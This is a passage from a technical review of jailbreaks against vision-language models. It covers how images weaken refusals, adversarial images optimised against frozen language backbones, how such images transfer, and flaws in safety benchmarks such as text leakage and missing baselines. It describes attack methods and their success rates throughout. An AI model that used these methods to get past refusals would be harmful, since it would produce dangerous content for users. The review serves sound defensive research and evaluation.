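- The per-request correction worked just as well with blank and noisy images, leaving unsafe rates of 1.2% and 1.5%.
- In a test of which layers matter, correcting only layers 5 to 24 left 16.9% of answers unsafe, compared with 4.3% for all layers.
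- A shared direction from VLSafe alone also worked on the jailbreak prompts, where unsafe answers fell from 21.5% to 6.1%.
- Scores on two tests of ordinary image questions fell by only about 2 points with the per-request version.

### Restoring refusals or adding new ones

If CMRM only undid the image's effect, a corrected model should be about as safe as the same model without an image. On VLSafe it nearly was, giving unsafe answers to 3.2% of prompts compared with 1.9%. But on the jailbreak prompts, corrected LLaVA-1.5-7B's unsafe rate was under 5%, compared with 12.7% without an image, and corrected ShareGPT4V's was 1.1%, compared with 10.2%. CMRM therefore also stopped some jailbreaks that work on these models in plain text.

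The problem is clearer in the blank-image condition. If the meaningless image is also blank, h_o equals h_c and a full correction gives exactly h_t, so the model should behave as it does with no image. But LLaVA-1.5-7B's unsafe rate on the jailbreak prompts was 4.2%, again far below the 12.7% without an image. CMRM may overshoot because it corrects every layer, and each correction carries over into the next layer, which adds its own.

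The extra safety could come from a general tendency to refuse, or from answers too poor to be harmful. A rerun by Wei and colleagues points towards the second explanation. In it, CMRM cut LLaVA-1.5-7B's score on MME, a test of yes-or-no questions about images, from 1,755 to 680. It barely reduced harmful answers to HADES requests with generated pictures (77.3% to 73.8%). Wei and colleagues were comparing CMRM with their own method, and their version may differ from the original, which reduced ability only slightly in Liu and colleagues' tests. But the two sets of results differ too much to treat the fall to 3.2% as settled.

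### A shift specific to successful jailbreaks

Wei and colleagues argue that CMRM moves too much. An image shifts the internal state partly because it contains ordinary visual information, and only some of the shift has to do with refusal. To isolate that part, they kept the written requests openly harmful and compared 50 that the model answered with 50 that it refused. If μ_jail and μ_ref are the average states of the two groups, the "jailbreak direction" is

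d = (μ_jail − μ_ref) / ‖μ_jail − μ_ref‖

They then measured how far the image moves a request in that direction:

s = (h_image − h_text) · d

Their defence replaces h_image with h_image − s·d, but only when s is more than a fifth of the length of the whole shift.

On HADES, removing the component along d cut LLaVA-1.5-7B's rate of harmful answers from 84.9% to 12.4%, while removing an equally large component in a random direction left it at 84.2%. When Wei and colleagues instead pushed the states of refused requests along d, the model answered between 68% and 80% of them, compared with at most 1.6% for a random direction. The words, images and weights didn't change, so this is good causal evidence that the direction controls refusal. The defence didn't change scores on MME or on ScienceQA, a set of school science questions, because ordinary requests rarely crossed the threshold.

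It is unclear whether the intervention restores the original text behaviour. By construction, d points from refusing to answering, so removing it pushes the model towards refusal whatever made it answer. The corrected rate of 12.4% is also well below the 26% that the original HADES experiment measured for LLaVA-1.5 with no image, although the judges differed. The correction may therefore make the model refuse requests that it answered as text. Ordinary ability tests wouldn't show whether it also refuses harmless requests that sound dangerous. Running XSTest's safe questions with an image, with and without the correction, would be a better check for both methods.

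Wei and colleagues also conclude that the model recognises the harm but fails to refuse it. The model's internal states support this, because they formed three separate groups for harmless requests, harmful requests it refused and harmful requests it answered. They add that many harmful answers contain safety warnings, but their list of warning phrases includes "please note that" and "it is important to note", which are common in ordinary advice.

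Models may be worse at recognizing harm when it is in the picture. In *Risk Awareness Injection*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen2-VL on FigStep and MM-SafetyBench, measuring how closely its visual tokens resembled the embeddings of words such as "violence" and "illegal". The tokens resembled these words less in successful attacks than in refused ones, and the gap grew in the deeper layers. Wang and colleagues infer that the risk signal in the visual tokens was too weak to trigger a refusal.

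This would explain why captions help, since they put the harmful meaning back into words. But the successful and refused attacks used different requests, so more blatant pictures could both resemble these words more closely and be refused more often, without the resemblance causing the refusals.

### Concentrated text safety and diffuse visual safety

Li and colleagues studied ten models and found dozens of safety neurons for text in each, but at most nine for images. They screened about a million neurons per model, switched off the best candidates one at a time, and compared the effect with that of 300 control neurons. They repeated the search three times with the neurons already found switched off, because other neurons can compensate for their loss.

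Switching off the visual neurons cut refusals by a median of 17 points on pictures similar to those used in the search. On another collection, it cut them by less than 4 points in all but one model. Li and colleagues conclude that safety is concentrated in a small group of neurons for text but spread out for images. This fits the account above, since an image could easily fail to activate a small group of neurons that responds mainly to text.

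Their second piece of evidence is less convincing. They report that text safety lies in about 5 directions of the model's internal state and visual safety in at least 50. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, removing one visual direction cut refusals by 30 points and removing 50 cut them by 53. But removing the same numbers of random directions cut refusals by 5 and 25 points. After subtracting those, the effect is 25 points for one direction and 28 for 50, so it barely grows. On the text side, removing 5 directions cut refusals by only 5 points, so those directions can't contain most of the model's text safety.

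The imbalance between text and visual neurons also appeared in four models that Li and colleagues class as natively multimodal, so it can't come only from adding images to a finished language model.

Li and colleagues also tested how the models responded to the same harmful words with different images. These are refusal rates for six of the ten, so higher is safer:

| Model | No image | Blank image | Harmless photo | Harmful image |
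|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 90.7% | 85.2% | 90.9% | 76.9% |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 85.6% | 95.6% | 99.3% | 95.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 97.0% | 98.5% | 99.8% | 98.1% |
| InternVL3.5-14B | 90.9% | 90.9% | 92.7% | 87.4% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 94.5% | 98.2% | 99.5% | 99.5% |
| GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking | 79.2% | 71.8% | 77.3% | 67.8% |

A blank image lowered refusals by more than 2 points in only two of the ten models, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and GLM-4.1V. In Qwen3-VL-2B it raised them by 10 points. For most of these models, then, removing the image could restore few refusals.

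Li and colleagues kept only requests that at least eight of the ten models refused as plain text, so the requests were easy to refuse. That can't fully explain the small effects, though. VLSafe's requests were also easy for LLaVA-1.5-7B, which gave unsafe answers to only 1.9% of them without an image, yet adding a blank image raised that rate by 55 percentage points. Most of these newer models seem much less sensitive to the mere presence of an image, at least on openly harmful requests.

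## Adversarial images on models whose language weights were never changed

If developers freeze the backbone and train only the connector, as MiniGPT-4's did, training cannot erode the backbone's safety. Any rise in harmful answers after adding an image must therefore come through the image and the connector.

Training can still affect safety when the backbone is frozen, because the connector learns from examples of helpful answers about pictures and its output becomes part of the backbone's prompt. Qi, Henderson and colleagues (2023) point out in *Visual Adversarial Examples Jailbreak Aligned Large Language Models* that tuning the input to a frozen language model can have effects comparable to retraining it. The connector might therefore learn to produce visual tokens that make the backbone more compliant, even when the picture is harmless. In the HADES experiment, a blank image added 6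 points to MiniGPT-4's rate of harmful answers, so tests of attacks on frozen models need two baselines, one with no image and one with an ordinary image.

An adversarial image is one whose pixels someone has optimised to change a model's behaviour, usually with full access to the model's weights. It can look like a slightly noisy photograph or random static.

### Three frozen models

Qi and colleagues attacked three models with frozen backbones: MiniGPT-4 and InstructBLIP, both built on the 13-billion-parameter Vicuna, and a version of LLaVA built on Llama-2-13B-Chat. LLaVA's training usually updates the backbone, but they skipped that step to preserve Llama 2's safety training, so their results don't apply to LLaVA models with tuned backbones in other studies.

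For MiniGPT-4, the researchers wrote 40 harmful instructions, sampled ten answers to each and judged each answer themselves. The table shows the share of harmful answers. The attacks in the table could change the image or text by any amount.

| Type of request | Ordinary image | Adversarial image | Adversarial text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks on identity groups | 26.2% | 78.5% | 58.5% |
| Disinformation | 48.9% | 91.1% | 68.9% |
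| Violence and crime | 50.1% | 84.0% | 24.0% |
| Hostility to humanity | 20.0% | 63.3% | 26.7% |

The attack aimed to produce hateful sentences about two groups and about humanity in general. It did not target disinformation or violent crime, so the increases in those categories are better evidence that the image weakened refusals overall.

"No attack" in this study means an ordinary image, and Qi and colleagues report no run without an image. The ordinary-image scores are already between 20% and 50%. Vicuna may answer that many of these requests on its own, and the ordinary image may also have raised the scores. In the FigStep tests, the Vicuna-13B version of MiniGPT-4 answered 83.4% of plain text questions. Freezing the backbone rules out erosion, but it doesn't show how much of the score comes from Vicuna and how much from the image.

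The three models also completed 1,225 pieces of text chosen to draw out toxic language. With an ordinary image, the share of toxic outputs was 34.8% for MiniGPT-4, 34.2% for InstructBLIP and 9.2% for LLaVA. With the strongest adversarial image for each model, the shares were 67.2%, 61.3% and 52.3%. LLaVA, whose Llama 2 backbone had the most thorough safety training, had the lowest share with an ordinary image but the largest increase. This test measures toxic language rather than refusals, though, so there is less evidence about Llama 2's refusals than about Vicuna's.

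Qi and colleagues tried a defence that also works as a control. They added noise to the adversarial images and then cleaned them with an image generator, which tends to destroy fine pixel patterns. For the strongest image, MiniGPT-4's toxic share fell from 67.2% to between 30% and 39%, close to its score with an ordinary image. An image was present throughout, so most of the rise must have come from the optimised pattern. The cleaning was less reliable on the image with the smallest changes, where two of the three noise levels lowered the share only from 53.6% to about 49%.

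### Adversarial text against the same weights

The adversarial text in the table had as many tokens as MiniGPT-4 receives for an image. It raised the share of toxic outputs from 34.8% to 54.8%, so optimised text can also defeat refusals when the language weights are unchanged. It had a weaker effect than the images, even though finding it took about 12 times as much computation.

Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023), in *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, explain why the failure of a weak text attack is poor evidence that a model is safe against text. They built test cases for the language model GPT-2 in which they knew from brute-force search that a successful input existed. The better of two existing text attacks found one in 11% of cases, and in 31% when it could use ten times as many tokens. They conjecture that better text attacks would succeed against text-only models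 too.

If they are right, the weakness was in the language model before anyone connected an image encoder. Images make it easier to exploit because pixel values can change in tiny steps, while words must be replaced whole. The rise from an adversarial image still counts as an image effect, since the written request stays the same. But comparing it with a plain text request combines the effects of the image and the optimisation. To compare how vulnerable the model is to text and to images, the attacks on both would need to be similarly strong.

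### Comparing frozen and tuned backbones

Carlini and colleagues attacked models including Mini GPT-4, which had a frozen Vicuna backbone, and LLaVA, whose Vicuna backbone had been tuned along with the connector. An attack counted as successful if the model produced a particular toxic phrase, and every attack succeeded on every model.

The attack succeeded 100% of the time on every model, so the results differ only in how much it had to change the starting image. The average distortion was 0.86 for LLaVA, 2.51 and 2.71 for two versions of Mini GPT-4, and 3.91 for LLaMA Adapter. The paper describes LLaVA as ten times more vulnerable than the others, but these figures give a factor of about three to four and a half.

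LLaVA may have been easier to attack for reasons other than tuning eroding its safety. It has a different image encoder from Mini GPT-4, and its connector is a single matrix, while Mini GPT-4 uses a more complex network that condenses the image into 32 tokens. A change in the pixels passes through the encoder and the connector before it reaches the backbone, so either could make the attack easier. The two models also had different training data. Carlini and colleagues attribute the difference in vulnerability to "implementation details".

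The measure is also only loosely related to refusal, because forcing a model to produce a chosen phrase differs from getting it to help with a harmful request. Each attack started from random noise, and the paper illustrates the models' normal behaviour with examples rather than rates, so there is no baseline for calculating a rise.

A better comparison would use two models with the same encoder, connector design and training data, one with its backbone frozen and the other with it tuned, and optimise a new image against each with equal effort. Qi and colleagues attacked a frozen LLaVA but not the tuned version. Lee and colleagues kept the rest of the training setup the same, but they froze only some layers and tested ordinary benchmark images.

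Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024), in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, provide indirect evidence that safety erosion matters little for this kind of attack. They optimised images against 30 models, some with safety-trained backbones and some without. Every attack succeeded, and safety training made little difference to how long the attacks took. If intact refusals offered much resistance, attacks on the safety-trained models should have taken longer.

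However, building these models involved training the backbone, and Schaeffer and colleagues note that this may have removed some of the safety training before the attack began. That objection doesn't apply to Qi and colleagues' Llama 2 model, which was frozen, and an adversarial image still made it far more toxic.

### Llama 3.2 Vision with and without an image

For at least part of the training of Llama 3.2 Vision, a newer model, Meta left the language weights unchanged to keep the text abilities of Llama 3.1 intact. Meta's *Llama 3.2* (2024) describes how the company instead trained an adapter, which does the connector's job, and updated the image encoder.

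Meta then put the model through several rounds of post-training, including some with safety data. Meta didn't specify in the announcement whether it kept the language weights frozen in those rounds. If it did, erosion is zero for this model too; otherwise, measuring erosion would require testing the matching Llama 3.1 model on the same requests.

*Universal Adversarial Attack on Aligned Multimodal LLMs* (Rahmatullaev, Druzhinina and colleagues, 2025) tested the 11-billion-parameter version without an image and with adversarial images, and compared it with three other models. The researchers optimised two images for each model, both meant to make it start its answer by agreeing. They also tried a text-only version, placing a phrase of agreement at the start of the model's answer.

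| Model | Question alone | Forced opening, text only | First adversarial image | Second adversarial image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5 Vision | 1.9% | 40.1% | 20.5% | 93.4% |
| Llama 3.2 Vision 11B | 2.9% | 14.7% | 48.3% | 65.0% |
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 3.4% | 16.0% | 48.3% | 72.9% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 18.5% | 45.3% | 43.2% | 87.3% |

Llama 3.2 Vision's rate of unsafe answers rose by 45 points with the first image and 62 with the second. The forced opening raised it by 12 points without any image, so part of the images' effect may come from getting the model to begin by agreeing. For Phi and LLaVA, the forced opening raised the rate more than the first image did.

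The text-only scores were a poor guide to how the models did under attack. Phi had the lowest score on the question alone and the highest with the second image. LLaVA scored about 17 points higher than Phi on the question alone but 6 points lower with the second image. This is more evidence that an adversarial image can succeed even when text refusals haven't been weakened, though four models that differ in so many ways can't establish a general rule.

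Rahmatullaev and colleagues didn't test an ordinary image, so the 62-point rise combines the effect of having any image with the effect of the optimised pixels. They also gave their judge, a version of Llama Guard, the answer without the request.

In Lou and colleagues' comparison, this model gave fewer harmful answers with MM-SafetyBench's images than when captions replaced them, so the mere presence of an image probably isn't the main problem for it.

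### Adversarial images seldom work on other models

Schaeffer and colleagues also tested whether an image optimised for one model works on others. Across more than 40 models, such images almost never worked on a second model, even when the two shared an image encoder or a language model. An image optimised against eight models at once worked on all eight but on none outside the group.

Adversarial images transferred partially, and only between near-copies of a model. Four models started from identical weights and differed only in whether their makers had added extra data to visual tuning. An image made for one of them raised the harmfulness score of the other three from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, compared with about 87.5% on the model it was made for. Images made for eight closely related models at once transferred strongly to a ninth, with one exception.

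The exception was a model whose connector was first trained separately, before the backbone and connector were trained together. Its starting weights and training data were otherwise the same, yet no image transferred to it. Schaeffer and colleagues infer that the way visual information enters the language model is critical to transfer. This is another reason to be careful about attributing differences between models to the backbone when their connectors differ.

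Qi and colleagues had reported results more favorable to attackers, but their main comparison shows only the strongest of four images for each pair of models. The averages below are calculated from the results for all four images, which appear in an appendix. Each score is the share of outputs that were toxic.

| Image made for → tested on | Ordinary image | Strongest of four | Average of four |
|---|---|---|---|
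| MiniGPT-4 → InstructBLIP | 34.2% | 57.5% | 55.0% |
| InstructBLIP → MiniGPT-4 | 34.8% | 52.4% | 45.1% |
| MiniGPT-4 → LLaVA | 9.2% | 17.9% | 12.1% |
| InstructBLIP → LLaVA | 9.2% | 20.6% | 11.5% |
| LLaVA → MiniGPT-4 | 34.8% | 44.8% | 34.2% |
| LLaVA → InstructBLIP | 34.2% | 46.5% | 37.5% |

The images transferred well between MiniGPT-4 and InstructBLIP, which share a Vicuna backbone and use the same type of image encoder. Images transferred between either of those models and LLaVA produced an average rise of at most 3.3 points.

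Later attacks may transfer better. Rahmatullaev and colleagues report that images optimised on three other models also raised LLaVA's rate of unsafe answers. *A Cross-Modal Prompt Injection Attack against Large Vision-Language Models with Image-Only Perturbation* (2026) describes images made for one version of MiniGPT-4 that forced a chosen output from several older models at least 90% of the time. The same attack worked only 8% of the time on Qwen2.5-VL. That test measured control over the output rather than answers to harmful requests, but it suggests that success on a few related models is weak evidence of success on newer ones.

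Some reported transfer may not be real. Schaeffer and colleagues examined a published example in which an adversarial image supposedly made LLaVA write a harmful article. They sent LLaVA the same request with no image and got almost the same answer. They also found that success rates could vary by about 10 points from random sampling alone, so a small rise without a baseline is weak evidence of transfer.

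If a benchmark gives every model the same adversarial images, a low score may only mean that the model differs from the one the images were made for. Typographic images don't have this particular problem, since they depend on what the model can read rather than on a pattern fitted to one model's weights.

A fixed set of adversarial images could make harmful training appear to improve safety. When Schaeffer and colleagues optimised an image for a model after one pass through its training data, the harmfulness score was about 87.5%. After two more passes through the same data, which were not meant to improve safety, the same image scored about 40%, close to the 30% baseline without an attack. A tester who optimised an image on a frozen model and reused it after tuning the backbone could see a similar fall. They would need to optimise a new image for the tuned model before concluding anything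 about its safety.

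## Benchmarks in which the text already gives the harm away

In an adversarial-image test, the attack is in the pixels. In many other image benchmarks, the written request already states the harm or contains a jailbreak, so the image adds little. A high score on such a benchmark can look like a weakness to images even when most of it comes from the text.

### JailBreakV's text attacks

*JailBreakV* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2024) turned 2,000 harmful questions into jailbreak prompts using methods designed for text-only language models. Template attacks put the question inside fixed jailbreak wording or add an optimised string to it. Persuasion attacks rephrase it persuasively, and logic attacks disguise its wording or approach it indirectly. The researchers tried about 90,000 of these prompts on eight language models and kept the 5,000 that worked on the most models.

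They then paired each prompt with four images, which gave 20,000 test items. Another 8,000 items use the image methods of FigStep and MM-SafetyBench. The table shows how often LLaVA-1.5-7B gave a harmful answer to the text attacks, as judged by Llama Guard:

| Text attack | Blank image | Random noise | Natural photo | Generated picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Template | 62.0% | 64.7% | 62.9% | 65.2% |
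| Persuasion | 31.3% | 27.8% | 26.3% | 36.3% |
| Logic | 59.5% | 60.8% | 54.1% | 67.6% |
| **All text attacks** | **59.9%** | **62.1%** | **60.3%** | **63.2%** |

The template attack's success rate varies by about 3 points across the four images. The other two attacks' rates vary more, and both attacks work best with the generated picture, which relates to the prompt's topic. But these two groups are small. The published percentages imply that over 90% of the 5,000 prompts were template attacks and about 74 were logic attacks, so the 13.5-point range for logic attacks amounts to about ten prompts.

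LLaVA-1.5-7B scores 46.8% on the whole benchmark. The text attacks contribute about 43.8 of those points, and the FigStep and MM-SafetyBench items contribute the other 3. The overall score therefore mostly measures how well text jailbreaks work on LLaVA.

Luo and colleagues conclude that these jailbreaks work regardless of the image input. Their results support this across the kinds of image they tested, but they never ran LLaVA without an image, so they can't rule out that the presence of an image matters. In the earlier image-removal tests, a blank image nearly doubled LLaVA-1.5-7B's rate of unsafe answers to a different set of jailbreak prompts. A similar effect here would raise the numbers in all four columns, so comparing the columns wouldn't reveal it.

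They also report that text attacks outperform image attacks. This comparison is unfair to the image attacks because the researchers had selected the text prompts for being successful but did not select the images this way.

### Why JailBreakV's backbone scores don't measure erosion

Even a score that depends mostly on text needs a backbone baseline to measure backbone erosion, because the jailbreaks may already have worked before visual tuning.

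Luo and colleagues ran the text attacks on the backbones too. Vicuna-7B answered 92.7% of them, and LLaVA-1.5-7B answered about 61%. The total rise (V − B) is therefore −31 points, which, taken at face value, would mean that visual tuning made the model much safer.

The backbone score is too high to be a fair baseline because Vicuna-7B was one of the eight models used to select the prompts. Choosing prompts that work on a model inflates its score, and some of those prompts will fail on any other model, whatever its safety training. Selection may not explain the whole gap, since Vicuna-13B wasn't among the eight and still answered 84.0% of the prompts, compared with about 66% for LLaVA-1.5-13B. However, two closely related models were among them, so the selection probably favoured prompts that work on Vicuna-13B too.

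InstructBLIP-7B answered only 27% to 32% of the prompts, over 60 points below the score for Vicuna-7B. Its backbone was frozen, so changed language weights can't explain the gap. The prompt template, the image, a different release of Vicuna or less detailed answers could all have contributed. To measure erosion, the researchers would have needed to run the vision-language models without an image, on prompts they hadn't selected using the backbones.

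*MMJailBench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a newer benchmark, supports the view that wording matters more than the image. It combines 272 harmful aims with six styles of wording, five kinds of relevant picture and two ways of giving the instruction (typed or drawn as an image). Across 16 models, the style of wording caused the most variation. Drawing the instruction didn't consistently raise the success rate, although pictures of authorisation documents and identity cards made models noticeably more likely to comply. Every request in the main test included a picture, so it has no text-only score either.

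### Defining and measuring text leakage

Hu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *VLSBench*, give a formal definition of text leakage, which they call visual safety information leakage. Their judge J rates the request rather than the model's answer. For a written request T and an image I that are unsafe together, the text leaks the harm if

J(T, I) = J(T) = unsafe

The judge can then recognise the request as unsafe without seeing the image, and a model could refuse it for the same reason.

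They measured leakage across a dataset by calculating R₁, the share of image-text pairs that the judge rates unsafe, and R₂, the share that it rates unsafe both as a pair and as text alone. The difference, R₁ − R₂, is the share of pairs whose harm appears only with the image.

| Dataset | R₁, Llama Guard | R₂, Llama Guard | Difference, Llama Guard | Difference, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeBench (FigStep's questions) | 54.80% | 54.40% | 0.40 points | 4.95 points |
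| JailBreakV, original questions | 65.36% | 65.00% | 0.36 points | 3.57 points |
| HarmBench, image part | 30.91% | 30.00% | 0.91 points | 4.36 points |
| VLSafe | 91.35% | 91.08% | 0.27 points | 0 points |

With Llama Guard as the judge, the difference is below 1 point on all four datasets. This is weaker evidence of leakage than it looks, because a judge that ignored images would give a difference of zero on any dataset. Hu and colleagues found that this version of Llama Guard recognised only 5% of unsafe answers in a sample from VLSBench, where the harm depends on the image. GPT-4o, with a prompt written for the task, recognised 84%, so its results are more convincing. They still indicate heavy leakage, but about one in fifteen unsafe SafeBench items needed the image.

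Leakage also depends on which text a tester sends with the picture. FigStep's text prompt is harmless, and *Transfer Safety Awareness for Cross-Modal Safety Drift in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) classifies FigStep as safe text with an unsafe image. But the SafeBench examples in the VLSBench paper repeat the picture's harmful content in the text, so Hu and colleagues probably paired the pictures with the original questions.

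An image can still affect the model when the text leaks the harm completely. VLSafe leaks almost completely, yet its harmless photographs made LLaVA-1.5-7B answer most of the requests unsafely in the image-removal tests. Leakage makes a benchmark a poor test of whether a model recognises harm in pictures, but the benchmark can still test whether an image stops the model from refusing, because the full request remains when the tester removes the image.

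### How VLSBench removes the harm from the text

VLSBench has 2,241 image-text pairs in which the text is meant to be harmless by itself. Hu and colleagues built it in four steps:

1. GPT-4o wrote harmful questions and matching image descriptions from a list of dangerous objects and scenes. Separately, the vision-language model Qwen2-VL-72B wrote harmful questions about existing images.
2. GPT-4o rewrote each question to remove the harmful information, then discarded versions that still leaked it or had lost their original meaning.
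3. An image generator drew the described scenes, and Qwen2-VL-72B checked the results, asking for new attempts where needed.
4. GPT-4o removed pairs that were mismatched or safe, and people reviewed the rest.

In one item, the text refers only to "this equipment" and the picture shows drugs and syringes. An answer counts as safe if it is a refusal or includes a suitable warning. LLaVA-1.5-7B gave safe answers to 6.6% of the requests and never refused outright. GPT-4o gave safe answers to 21.4%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 94.7%.

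### Text-only safety training on leaky and leak-free tests

Hu and colleagues wanted to explain a puzzling result from Chakraborty and colleagues, who had made LLaVA safer against image attacks by training it on text alone. They suspected that the tests leaked, so they compared text-only and image-text safety training on leaky benchmarks and on VLSBench. These are shares of safe answers, so higher is safer:

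| Model and safety training | JailBreakV | SafeBench | VLSafe | VLSBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, none | 51.1% | 50.6% | 25.3% | 6.6% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, text examples | 95.8% | 96.4% | 99.6% | 14.0% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, image-text examples | 81.9% | 99.2% | 96.0% | 21.3% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, text preferences | 90.1% | 90.6% | 98.0% | 14.0% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, image-text preferences | 97.1% | 96.6% | 99.9% | 27.0% |
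| Qwen2-VL-7B, none | 87.5% | 87.2% | 77.5% | 13.8% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B, text examples | 98.9% | 98.8% | 99.9% | 67.4% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B, image-text examples | 99.8% | 100% | 99.2% | 78.4% |

Training LLaVA on text examples nearly solved the three leaky tests but raised its VLSBench score by only 7 points. This is good evidence that a model can do well on the leaky tests without learning to recognise harm in images.

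The paper's second conclusion, that image-text training works better when the text doesn't leak the harm, is less well supported. The preference-training results give the fairest comparison, because the text-only version used the same kind of data with the images removed. Image-text preference training scored 13 points higher than text-only on VLSBench and 6 points higher on SafeBench. But differences in points can be misleading when scores are near 100%. The odds of a safe answer were about 2.3 times as high with image-text training on VLSBench and 2.9 times as high on SafeBench, so by this measure its advantage was no larger on VLSBench, the leak-free test.

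Qwen2-VL is a clearer exception. Text examples raised its VLSBench score by 54 points, over four-fifths of the gain from image-text examples. It evidently applied much of what it learned from text to harm shown in pictures, though some of the gain may come from warning users more often about everything. The paper doesn't test harmless requests in the same format, which would help show whether it does.

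The rerun of Chakraborty and colleagues' unlearning method also weakens their evidence that text training can fix image failures. The retrained LLaVA gave safe answers to at least 95% of requests on the tests whose text reveals the harm, but it scored zero on two tests of ordinary image ability because it kept repeating itself. A different unlearning method preserved most of LLaVA's abilities but reached only 11.7% on VLSBench.

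### What harmless text costs

Removing the image from a VLSBench item also removes the harmful content, as it does with MM-SafetyBench's reworded questions, so the text-only score no longer measures refusal of the same harm.

Hu and colleagues ran this condition on 200 items. Without images, Qwen2-VL-7B's outright refusals rose from 1.0% to 19.5%, even though the questions had become harmless. The model may have been declining to discuss a picture it hadn't received. The judge would count such an answer as safe, although it has nothing to do with safety training.

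When captions replaced images, Qwen2-VL-7B's share of safe answers rose from 16.0% to 22.5%, but InternVL2.5-8B's fell from 17.0% to 11.5%. The researchers conclude that captions make models safer overall, but these two results conflict, and differences of about 6 points on 200 items could be chance. They also gave the captions to two language models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B. Neither is the backbone of any vision-language model tested, so their scores can't serve as B.

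### Four combinations of text and image

Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *USB*, sort safety tests by whether the text and the image are each risky or safe by themselves. The sorting also determines which of the two causes a test can reveal:

| Text | Image | Example | What remains without the image | What the test can reveal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky | Safe | VLSafe | the full harmful request | erosion, if the backbone gets the same text; the effect of adding a harmless image |
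| Risky | Risky | HADES requests with harmful photos | the full harmful request | erosion, with the same baseline; the extra effect of harmful image content |
| Safe | Risky | FigStep as designed | a harmless instruction | failure to refuse harm shown in the image, but not erosion on its own |
| Safe | Safe | SIUO | a harmless question | failure to recognise harm that arises from the combination, but not erosion on its own |

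When the text alone is safe, a tester needs a written version of the whole request to check whether the model would refuse it. Without that control, a failure could mean that the image bypassed refusals that still work on text, that the model misread the image, or that the model would have answered the written version too.

USB covers all four combinations. These are attack success rates on its public-safety questions:

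| Model | Risky text, risky image | Risky text, safe image | Safe text, risky image | Both safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2.6% | 3.0% | 20.5% | 32.0% |
| GPT-4o | 13.0% | 12.5% | 52.7% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 25.5% | 26.8% | 67.9% | 80.7% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 82.8% | 80.9% | 87.5% | 85.8% |

The first three models failed far more often when the text was safe. A benchmark with mostly risky text would therefore make them look much safer than one with safe text. Each column contains different questions, though, so the differences between columns aren't image effects. Every item also has an image, so even the risky-text columns measure V rather than T.

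Putting a whole benchmark in one category can hide differences between its items. *EviSafe* (Li and Liu, 2026) labels the source of risk in each of 1,181 scenarios, with text-only risk as one of eight types. It also includes variants that remove or replace the risky evidence. Across 11 models, only 30% to 58% of the relevant pairs got both a refusal or warning for the unsafe original and a helpful answer for the safe variant. A tester could use such labels to analyse text-only risks separately, but would still need to remove the images and test the backbone to measure erosion.

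### CSR-Bench's written version of each request

Liu, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *CSR-Bench*, provide the written control that VLSBench lacks. The safety part of their benchmark has 1,087 items in which the text and the image are each meant to look harmless. For every item, Google's Gemini combined the image and the question into one sentence that keeps the original intent. The table converts the published safety scores into rates of unsafe answers:

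| Model | Written version (T) | With image (V) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 52.2% | 61.1% | +8.9 points |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 44.3% | 53.6% | +9.3 points |
| Ovis2.5-9B | 50.0% | 63.8% | +13.8 points |
| MiniCPM-4.5 | 59.8% | 55.1% | −4.7 points |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 29.5% | 29.7% | +0.2 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 36.8% | 45.1% | +8.3 points |

Twelve of the 13 models with both scores did worse with the image, but most of the failures remained when the request was entirely in text.

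The differences can't be attributed to the image alone, because Gemini's sentence, like a caption, may state the danger more plainly than the picture did. The selection of items also favours finding an image effect. Of the items adapted from existing datasets, Liu and colleagues kept only those where Qwen2.5-VL-7B gave an unsafe or borderline answer to the version with an image. They didn't filter the written versions the same way, so some of Qwen2.5-VL's 9.3-point difference may come from the selection.

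A benchmark that starts from openly harmful requests gives a tighter upper limit on erosion. *Omni-Safety under Cross-Modality Conflict* (2026) presents the same 520 harmful requests in different forms. Qwen2.5-Omni-7B refused over 90% of requests in a single form, such as text, but only about 75% in combined forms, such as text with an image. Because the model refused over 90% in text, erosion can have lowered its refusal rate by at most about 10 points on these requests. CSR-Bench's limit for LLaVA is 52.2 points, which is too high to be very informative.

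Liu and colleagues attribute the poor scores on written requests partly to weak safety awareness in the backbones, but they didn't test any backbones. Such a test would be easy, since a text-only model can read the written requests. Running Vicuna on the written requests given to LLaVA, with the same judge and settings, would show how much of the 52.2% was there before visual tuning.

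## Changing the image while the written request stays fixed

CSR-Bench compares a prompt made of a picture and a question with a prompt made of a single sentence, so the words change along with the image. An image-swap test changes only the picture and keeps the model and the words fixed, so erosion can't be the cause of any difference in the results.

*Which Image Property Carries the Jailbreak?*, from a team at New York University, applies this idea in the most detail. The researchers ran 313 harmful requests from StrongREJECT, a public test set, on five models with many different images. GPT-4o mini judged the answers. An answer counted as a success if it wasn't a refusal and scored at least half marks for being specific and convincing.

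### No image, a harmless image and an attack image

The team first sent each request as plain text, then the same text with an unrelated, harmless photograph. They also ran four published image attacks. These included FigStep; MML, which disguises the text in the picture; and CS-DJ, which puts parts of the request in a grid with other pictures.

| Model | Text only | Harmless photo | FigStep | MML | CS-DJ |
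|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.3% | 0.0% | 0% | 81% | 28% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.6% | 0.0% | 1% | 2% | 32% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.3% | 0.0% | 13% | 90% | 29% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 6.7% | 4.8% | 29% | 96% | 60% |
| GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking | 8.6% | 10.9% | 73% | 78% | 84% |

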